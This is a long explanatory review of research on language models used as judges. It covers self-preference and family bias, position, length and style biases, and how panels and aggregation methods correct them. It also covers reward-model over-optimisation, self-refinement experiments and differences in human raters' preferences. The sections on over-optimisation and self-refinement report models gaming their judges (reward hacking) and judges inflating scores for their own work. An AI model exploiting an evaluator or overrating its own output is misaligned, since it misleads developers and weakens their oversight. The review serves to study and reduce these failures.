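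A reader discussing *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a third possibility, that a model assesses an answer by in effect answering the question again and comparing the two. Two attempts by one model agree more often than attempts by different models, so the judge will tend to mark its own answer right. But a judge that believes Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases would approve that answer from any other model too.

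The remedy depends on why models favour their own answers. Rewriting answers in a neutral style might help if models recognise their own writing or prefer familiar text. It would not help if the judge shares the mistaken beliefs that produced an answer, because only a judge with different beliefs would catch those mistakes.

### Tests with different controls

Much of what earlier studies counted as self-preference may be guessing on hard questions, like Q's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* with the control in the last column of the table above. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with other models' answers to the same question that were also worse than the reference. Across 16 models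 and nine datasets, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared on average.

For example, Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answers to competition mathematics problems 31% of the time and other models' wrong answers 36% of the time. The researchers also repeated the news-summary test from 2024, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were worse. On one-sentence summaries, GPT-4 showed the opposite of self-preference, choosing its own summary 47% of the time when it was worse and another model's summary about 70% of the time when that one was worse.

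The 89.6% average includes judges whose preference turned negative, so it hides some strong biases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65% of the time and other models' wrong answers 42% of the time. The overall results were similar, though less precise, when Roytburg and colleagues compared only answers with the same mistake, so shared beliefs probably don't explain all of the remaining bias.

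Objective criteria don't prevent self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges mark whether answers met criteria that a program could also check. They then divided one error rate by another:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge marks as passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as passes)

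A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. A ratio of 20 means GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of unrelated models' failures, since it can't have passed more than 100% of its own. GPT-5's failures may be subtler and harder for any judge to spot, so the researchers also grouped programs that the 12 judges had found about equally hard to assess and made the comparison within each group. GPT-5's ratio still ranged from 7 to 15 in the three harder groups.

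The bias was much weaker on instructions such as "use no commas". Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Pombal and colleagues also tested the judges on medical conversations, using a majority vote of five models as the standard because no program could check the answers. After adjusting for how strict each judge was, GPT-5 gave itself between four and five extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves.

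Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday requests, and paired answers whose scores out of ten were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own.

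Of the 20 models, 17 showed a statistically significant bias, eight towards their own answers and nine against them. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Despite this bias, it was the best of the 20 at picking the better answer when the difference in quality was large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%.

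The baseline in this test corrects for judges that change their choice when the order of the answers changes, but not for a judge's preferences in style. It counts each pair from both sides, so a preference for headings, for example, cancels out of the baseline. If the judge also uses headings in its own answers, that preference remains in its self-preference score.

### One answer, eight judges

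In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. This method needs no separate standard of quality because it compares different judges' rankings of the same answer.

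All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows three of the models. The average places, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), are calculated from the reported win rates and biases.

| Judge | How often it ranked its own answer above another | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place others gave them | Bias in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
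| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate, but the other judges also thought its answers were the best. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower win rate but three times the bias. Without the two GPT judges, the average bias would be much lower, at about 0.77 places.

Scores and rankings can also give different impressions of the same judge. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of 5 than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of competing answers. It evidently marked all answers strictly, but other models' answers more strictly than its own.

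The bias was about the same (1.26 places) when Ansari and colleagues removed the list of grading criteria. It was smaller, between 0.5 and 0.6 places, when the judges ranked simulated consultations with patients. But a model that ranks its own answer higher than the other seven do could be right, since they might have missed something, and doctors had not yet finished reviewing the answers.

### Judging without any writing

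In all of these tests, a judge could respond to the style of the writing. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed this cue by having ten models choose story elements instead of writing. They gave the models a list of 200 elements, each a one-sentence description of an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model chose 20 that would make a good story, and did this 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

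The ten models then scored all 300 selections out of 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven models gave their own selections higher scores on average. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the judges still favoured their own selections by 0.18 points. This bias fell to zero when the researchers excluded two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores. They also found no significant average bias when they kept all ten judges and allowed the size of the bias to vary between them, though the bias varied considerably.

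Judges gave selections higher scores when told the selections were their own. Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, then showed them to the judge again one at a time, described as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the descriptions were false. The judge's own selections averaged 4.92 when described as its own and 4.50 when described as another model's. Selections by other models averaged 4.91 and 4.48. The description shifted the score by about 0.43 points, and the true author made almost no difference.

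The effect was smaller and less consistent when the judges assessed research proposals. Describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1.

### Why the results differ

Each control rules out some explanations and leaves others open.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What could still look like self-preference |
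|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Votes for the judge's own worse answers and for other models' worse answers | A taste for its own style |
| Pombal and colleagues | Errors on the judge's own failures and on unrelated models' failures | A taste for its own style, or repeating its own mistake |
| Yang and colleagues | Choices between the judge's own answers and others of similar quality | A taste for its own style, or repeating its own mistake |
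| Ansari and colleagues | The judge's ranking of its answer and other judges' rankings of it | Either of these, or a correct view that the others lack |
| Chae and colleagues | Blind scores for the judge's own selections and for others' | A taste for certain story material |

The experiment by Chae and colleagues was the only one to remove writing style, and the only one to find no overall preference when the judges worked blind. This suggests that much of the bias elsewhere comes from style, or from what a model thinks a good answer should contain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiment also used a different task, choosing story elements, which has no right answers as answering a question does.

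Some of the remaining disagreement comes from averaging, which can hide strong biases in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues measured biases from +31 to −23 percentage points, but the average across all 20 judges was less than 2 points. The raw scores for story selections also went in both directions, with Kimi K2.6 scoring its own selections 1.09 points higher than others' and a small Qwen model scoring its own 0.90 points lower.

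The studies also seem to disagree about whether it matters if judges know who wrote an answer. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with the name of the model that wrote it, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. But a model may not connect a product name with itself, whereas the phrase "your own selection" is unambiguous. The judges in that study also ranked eight answers side by side, which gave them more information than a judge has when it scores one selection alone.

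Other conflicts are harder to explain. All eight judges in the medical study favoured their own answers, while nearly half of the judges in the study of everyday requests favoured other models' answers. The studies used different models and subjects, but results also varied for a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own answers to everyday requests, yet it was 1.8 times as likely to overlook its own coding failures as those of unrelated models. Its bias evidently depends on the task or how researchers measure it, so one test can't show whether a judge is fair in general.

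Findings also differ on whether more capable models are more biased. Roytburg and colleagues found more self-preference in larger models, even with their control, while Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between self-preference and the quality of a model's answers. In the medical study, the size of the bias did not vary with answer quality either.

### Model families and trained character

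Companies often release families of related models, and a model acting as judge may favour others in its family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four older families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers from all four families, seeing each pair in both orders. No judge assessed its own answers, so any bias had to come from how the models were related.

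The Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama judges each gave their own family's answers more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. The difference was 7.6 points for Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading here too, because it ignores how other judges treated the same answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge looks biased by 16 points, since it gave Qwen answers 62% of the available support and the other families' answers about 46%. The Yi judge looks fair, since it gave Yi answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. But judges from other families gave Qwen's answers 54.4% and Yi's 42.1%.

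Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, judges assigned each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when the answer came from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the bias, because something else could make a judge both find an answer predictable and rate it highly. The evidence on familiarity is also mixed. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference correlated with a judge's ability to recognise its own answers and with the length of those answers, but less with perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to the model).

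Judges can also favour models outside their own family. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on experiments in which judges tended to favour models that made errors similar to their own.

Developers also train models to have a particular character (a set of dispositions and values). Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different characters score the same stories. The judge's character shifted its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Judges were also no better at recognising the writer model's character when it came from their own family. Changing a judge's character may therefore change the standards it applies to all answers, even if it shows little favouritism.

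### Hidden names, outside judges and panels

Hiding who wrote each answer is worth doing, but it leaves most of the bias in place. A description such as "your own selection" can shift scores, and prompts for self-critique often label the answer as the model's own. But in the medical study, the bias was slightly larger with names hidden than with names shown, so the judges must have been responding to something in the answers themselves.

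Changing how the judge evaluates answers can help more. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges scored answers individually or marked them against a list of criteria than when they chose between two answers. When the judge must choose, Yang and colleagues suggest having it pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and taking the majority. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four models that showed it most, though much of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

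A developer can also use a separate model as the judge. It has no answers of its own to favour, but it may still favour related models or models trained on text it wrote. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence of such favouritism. This matters because developers often use a strong model to write training examples, and sometimes use the same model to judge the results, as with GPT-5 and CriticGen. A judge from another company that had no part in producing the training data is safer.

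Using several judges reduces the effect of each one's bias. In the test with checkable instructions, a majority vote of judges from five families was at least as accurate as its members were individually and showed less self-preference, though still some. Most of the benefit came from including accurate judges, and less from mixing families.

The choice of judges affects a panel's verdicts. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four model families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates. The outcome changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism does not explain all of these changes, since removing one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes.

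Even a panel that includes no models related to the one being judged can fail if its members make the same mistakes, just as repeated votes by one judge can. If three of five judges, each right 70% of the time, always gave the same verdict, they would decide every vote. The developer would see five votes, but the majority would be no more accurate than a single judge.

Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (2026) describes a method that takes shared errors into account. It learns from a collection of verdicts without any human labels, by repeating two steps:

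1. Estimate the probability that each item's true label is positive, given the judges' votes.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate how reliable each judge is, and which pairs agree more often than their reliability would predict.

Judges that largely duplicate each other then get less weight. A more flexible version also lets the pattern of agreement depend on the right answer. Balasubramanian, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, gives an example with three judges, two of which tend to agree when the right answer is 0 and disagree when it is 1. A disagreement between those two is evidence for 1, which a simple vote count would miss.

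The method's original tests used ten judges and three yes-or-no tasks. In deciding whether a retrieved passage was relevant to a question, the best version was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a simple majority vote and 82.0% for a vote weighted by each judge's estimated reliability. In detecting toxic text, the figures were 79.2%, 69.5% and 69.4%. The method needs enough judges and items to estimate these relationships well, and like a simple majority vote, it can't detect a mistake that every judge makes.

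## What else misleads a judge, and what happens when a model trains against it?

Judges from different model families can make the same mistake because they respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as an answer's length. Researchers test for such a feature by changing it, leaving the content alone, and asking the judge again. Suppose a judge prefers Moon answer A, the correct two-sentence explanation, to answer B, the hide-and-seek story. If the judge switches to B after someone reformats B as a bulleted list, the bullets changed the verdict, because B's astronomy is as wrong as before.

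*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) turned this into a general test that runs the judge before and after each change and reports the share of verdicts that stay the same. Judges also change some verdicts at random, so that share needs a baseline. If a judge reverses 12% of its verdicts after a rewrite but 4% when it sees the same pair again, the rewrite accounts for about 8 of the 12 percentage points.

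*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 possible biases in this way. The table shows, in percent, how susceptible three judges were to four of these biases. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an older model, and the other two date from early 2025.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0 | 11.2 | 22.5 |
| Attractive presentation | 41.1 | 22.1 | 17.6 |
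| Assertive tone | 35.3 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| Order of the answers | 52.8 | 9.6 | 7.9 |

The newer judges did far better on all four, but presentation still misled Claude about a fifth of the time, and length misled DeepSeek-R1 about as often.

### Order

The order of two answers is the easiest feature to isolate, because swapping them leaves their wording unchanged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges favoured the answer shown first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found the same bias on all five of its criteria and in all five languages it reports. On overall quality, the judges chose the same answer in both orders in 70.3% of comparisons, whichever answer came first in 16.4%, and whichever came second in 5.4%.

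Judges vary widely around these averages. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 departed from an even split by 8 points. The direction of the bias also varies. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that GPT-4 favours the second answer.

One likely cause is that a judge has to pick an answer even when it can't tell the two apart, and the order of the answers can then determine its choice. This would explain why most judges in the study by Norman and colleagues changed more verdicts on the harder test set.

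The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which correcting for order raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. The method doubles the number of judgments and removes the bias by discarding verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, about 22% of comparisons would become ties, which give a policy no information about which answer is better.

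### Length

The effect of length is harder to isolate because a longer answer often contains more information. The 2023 study padded 23 answers with repetition to lengthen them without adding information. Two of its three judges preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

Another method counts only a judge's extra preference for longer answers, compared with people's, as bias, because human raters may also choose longer answers, sometimes for good reason. *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. The average judge favoured them by 4.7 points more than people did, while two small models favoured them slightly less.

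Researchers can also estimate the effect of length from a large set of verdicts and then subtract it, which is called length control. In simplified form, they fit this equation:

log-odds that the judge picks A = quality of A − quality of B + effect of order + b × (length of A − length of B)

A positive b means the judge favours the longer of two equally good answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* fitted a model of this kind to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench and estimated b at 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. Researchers can correct a result for this bias by setting the length term to zero. If A's advantage in quality is 0.8 but B's extra length takes away 0.5, the judge picks A with probability sigmoid(0.3), or 57%. The corrected probability is sigmoid(0.8), or 69%.

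The correction can remove too much. If an answer is longer because it covers something the user needed, the length term may absorb part of its advantage in quality, which the correction will then remove.

### Format and confident tone

For these features, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) builds pairs in which the style favours the wrong answer. In its test of tone, the wrong answer describes a claim as definitively established, while the right answer describes it as only possible. In its test of format, the wrong answer has typeset equations and steps with headings, while the right answer is plain text. These pairs test whether style can outweigh correctness. A judge that doesn't know the right answer will also fail them, so its results should be compared with those on the same pairs in a neutral style.

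Format may now be a bigger problem than position. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges from four companies and reported style-bias scores of 0.76 to 0.92, compared with 0.04 or less for position bias. The style scores look far worse than the 22% for Claude in the table above, so the size of the bias evidently depends heavily on what researchers change and how they count.

While a judge reads an answer, it holds a large set of internal numbers called its hidden state. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that surface features such as an academic-looking citation shift this state along a particular direction, and uses that direction to analyse and alter the judge's scoring.

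The easiest remedy is to warn the judge about a bias in its prompt, one of the methods in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. Developers can also train the judge on matched pairs. If response A is better than response B, they can show the pair with formatting on A, on B, on both and on neither, and label A as the right choice each time. Formatting then can't predict the label, so the judge earns no reward for relying on it. *FairJudge* trains a judge to resist bias, follow rubrics and give scores that fit its choices, and reports better agreement as a result.

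Controlled changes can also expose biases that a whole panel shares. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) vary surface features, record how each judge's scores move, and use the pattern to correct the panel's combined verdict. Compared with other ways of combining judges, their method cut the average scoring error by up to 26.8% and raised accuracy on yes-or-no and preference tasks by up to 5.3 points.

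### Finding biases from human disagreement

All of these tests need someone to suspect a bias first. *BiasScope* (2026) used language models to search for unknown biases, then used the results to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which even strong judges made many errors. But a feature that sways a judge may also sway people, in which case it could be part of what they want.

In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), Koo, Jung and colleagues at Yonsei University and Microsoft collected 1,830 cases from five public preference datasets where human and model verdicts unanimously conflicted. They looked for features of the answers that could explain these conflicts. Then they took cases where the judge and people agreed, rewrote answers to change one feature, and measured how often the judge reversed its verdict. Because the original verdict matched human preference, a reversal is more likely to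 be a mistake.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives the average reversal rates for five features.

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The article's summary gives 28.6% as the average for all five, but the five figures average 16%. GPT-4o was more susceptible to lists than the average judge, reversing 39.4% of its verdicts.

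Some of these features change an answer's content as well as its style. An answer that focuses more on implementation contains different advice, and a comprehensive list may include more information than the paragraph it replaces. Some reversals may therefore be reasonable.

Koo and colleagues reduce the biases without retraining the judge. They use regression to estimate how much each feature shifts the judge's decision, then subtract that amount. This corrected about 31.8% of the shifts that bias had caused.

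In a separate test, GPT-4o reversed 36.6% of its verdicts when Koo and colleagues changed an answer's length. Norman and colleagues instead checked whether the longer answer in existing pairs tended to win, and found a correlation of only 0.003 between length and GPT-4o's verdicts. Both results can hold because the studies measured different things.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers. In 30 pairs the answers are about equally good, and the judge always picks the longer one. In the other 70 it picks the better answer, which is the longer one only 20 times, perhaps because long answers often ramble. The longer answer wins 50 of the 100 comparisons, so length and verdict appear unrelated. But if someone pads the shorter answer in each of the 30 close pairs until it is the longer one, all 30 verdicts will reverse.

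Reversals also count in both directions, so a judge that sometimes rewards padding and sometimes penalises it could have a high reversal rate and no correlation. The correlation therefore shows that length doesn't distort an average comparison on MT-Bench, but not that a policy would gain nothing by writing longer answers.

### The first measured curve

A bias that affects few of a judge's verdicts in a test can do more harm in training, because training makes whatever the judge rewards more common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure how this over-optimisation develops.

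Human labels for every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave to the policy's answers.

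The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The curve depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, d, as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n has the policy write n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The gold scores followed these formulas:

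- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α / (2β). The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
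| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its predictions remained accurate for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data reached higher peaks. Proxies of every size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training but didn't over-optimise more.

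Random noise in the judge's scores can't explain the fall in quality. If half the variation in the scores is normally distributed noise unrelated to quality, an extra point of score still brings half a point of quality on average, so quality keeps rising, though more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the policy must reach answers that the judge overrates because they are worse in some way it doesn't detect.

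Training without a separate reward model also leads to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Building a length correction into the training did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Correcting for length therefore leaves other shortcuts available to the model.

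### Judges that reason and judges with rubrics

Gao and colleagues used scalar reward models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with language models as judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120B, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models to match its scores, used these judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the results. In the agreement figures below, 100 means a perfect match with the gold judge.

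| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | Over-optimised |
| 14 billion, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Over-optimised |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Over-optimised |
| 4 billion, reasoning, first imitates gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, first imitates gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

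A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will work in training. The rubric judge had the highest agreement and still failed. Among judges that only gave a score, larger ones allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but none prevented it.

The rising scores in the last two rows were also misleading. Some judges give high scores to text with little useful content, and the researchers found this happening when they read the policies' answers. One of these policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. Several attempts to fix the problem by rewriting the gold judge's instructions failed.

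This result weakens any claim of progress that relies only on a model's verdicts, even if that model is a stronger judge that wasn't used in training. It also shows that experiments with a gold model can't detect a decline that the gold model's scores don't reflect.

### One model as author and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's scores for its own work with people's scores, and found that the model's scores can diverge from quality even without training.

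In one experiment, a model revised 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications, each over five rounds. The same model acted as both judge and author, with different instructions for each role. The judge scored the essay out of 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested changes. The author then rewrote the essay in response. Both roles had the same rubric, and neither was told that the other was a language model.

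People with a background in the humanities graded every version against that rubric. Three graded each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. The same model also scored each version as an "offline" judge, without seeing the earlier rounds.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Conventions were the only criterion on which both kept rising. On depth, detail and style, human scores stopped improving after one round or got worse towards the end. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores were rising again by the later rounds.

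The researchers suspected that the author and judge shared shortcuts because they were the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the offline judge was also the same model and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also depended on how many earlier rounds the researchers showed each role. The gap appeared when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

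With only 23 essays in each condition, a gap could go undetected, so this doesn't prove that different histories solve the problem. The offline judge's results are stronger evidence for an easy precaution, having the judge score each draft with no record of its earlier advice. A judge that sees its own suggestions carried out may be scoring how well the draft follows them instead of how good the essay is.

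The models are old, and later ones may inflate their scores less. The experiment also ran only five rounds of editing and changed no model weights. Self-rewarding training adapts the author to the judge over thousands of updates, so the author has far more opportunity to exploit a weakness they share.

### Refreshing, restraining and checking

A judge goes wrong on answers unlike those it learned from, so developers can collect labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the judge. This should move the peak of the curve further out, but there is little direct evidence. In the AudioRSI experiment, replacing the judge regularly beat keeping it fixed by only about ten questions. A retrained judge also needs outside information, because one that learns only from its own verdicts can become more biased, as the Meta-Rewarding judge did.

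Another common defence, used by the InstructGPT developers, is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping training early. The model ended up closer to its starting point, but at any given distance its quality was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A penalty did not prevent over-optimisation in Liu and colleagues' experiments either. It can limit the damage, but the developer still has to know how much drift to allow.

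Developers can write rules that block particular shortcuts in advance, but only shortcuts that someone has already noticed. Kimi K2's rubrics, for example, forbid self-justification and praise for the user.

Checks by human raters can reveal the rest. The developer has people compare a random sample of the policy's newest answers with earlier ones, and stops training when the judge's scores keep rising but the raters' preference for the newer answers does not. A sample of 100 comparisons would miss a slow decline, because the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points either way. With 1,000 comparisons, it is about 3 points. Raters also have weaknesses, such as preferring answers that agree with them, and a policy can learn to exploit those too.

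## Whose preferences does the judge learn?

Human raters can catch a judge's mistakes only from their own point of view. Developers usually use "user preference" to mean the average choice of raters they pay, such as the InstructGPT contractors. That average is a poor guide when users want different things.

Suppose the parent in the Moon example had set no limit on length. One correct answer takes two sentences. Another correct answer takes three paragraphs and suggests acting out the phases with a torch and an orange. If 60% of users want the short answer and 40% want the long one, and the raters are split the same way, 60% of the pooled labels favour the short answer. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a score difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, and applies it to every user. Training then makes short answers more likely whoever is asking, so the same 40% of users keep getting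 answers they don't want.

Developers can't detect the problem from the judge's accuracy. Its verdicts match 60% of the labels, as they would if every user chose the short answer six times out of ten. Developers can tell the two situations apart only if they record who gave each label and collect several labels from each person.

Pooled choices also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose the majority would give the short answer 6 out of 10 and the long one 5, while the minority would give them 2 and 9. The short answer wins 60% of comparisons, but its average rating is 4.4, against 6.6 for the long one. Someone has to decide whether the judge should follow the win rate or the average rating.

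### How much people differ

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then wrote their own prompts, rated up to four answers to each opening prompt, and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The researchers asked for many of the conversations to be about values or controversial subjects, so PRISM probably overstates how much people differ over everyday requests.

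Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their values. The average rating for that was 54, and responses covered most of the scale. Differences in topic don't fully explain the differences in their ratings, because people still disagreed when they asked the same question, such as "Does God exist?", which both religious and non-religious participants asked.

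The choice of raters therefore affects who benefits. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each picked one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the US sample, compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white participants picked models that served the population better on average but non-white participants worse. No model suited everyone. US participants preferred the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others chosen at random.

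Part of the disagreement is noise. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, for which 530 of the participants returned in 2025. Each person talked to four models, then both rated and ranked them. Their ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 68.8% of the time, so a judge that identified a person's favourite that often would already be doing well.

### Predicting one person's choices

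A developer could try to serve both the 60% and the 40% by telling the judge about the person asking. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) gave GPT-4 a profile of a real person and asked which of two responses that person had chosen. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used harder pairs, on which several model judges disagreed, and compared giving the judge a profile with giving it the person's past choices. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also gave the judge people's explanations of their past verdicts, and allowed a neutral verdict. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o read a participant's four conversations and had to pick the participant's favourite model.

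| Test | What the judge was given about the person | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, PRISM | Profile from the survey | 72.8% | 50% |
| Dong and colleagues, opinion polls | Demographics | 63.5% | 50% |
| Ryan and colleagues, hard PRISM pairs | Nothing | 54.4% | 50% |
| The same pairs | Demographics | 53.9% | 50% |
| The same pairs | Past choices | 57.8% | 50% |
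| He and colleagues, harmlessness | Nothing | 48.2% | 33% |
| The same task | Eight past verdicts with reasons | 58.1% | 33% |
| PRISM-X, favourite of four models | Profile from the survey | 40.1% | 25% |

The highest figure, GPT-4's accuracy of about 73% on PRISM, is the least informative about personal taste, because it barely changed when Dong and colleagues cut the profiles down to the person's religion. They suggest that in many pairs one answer was so much better that almost anyone would have chosen it. On the opinion polls, the same cut lowered accuracy by four or five points, to about 59%, so the fuller profile helped there, but only slightly.

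The main weakness may be in the profiles, because people given the same information did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 of the poll questions, GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time and a majority of three crowdworkers 63.3%. Knowing someone's age and education is rarely enough to predict a specific preference. GPT-4's certainty ratings gave some indication of when a profile was sufficient. It was right about 80% of the time when it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, but only 16% of the poll questions received such a rating.

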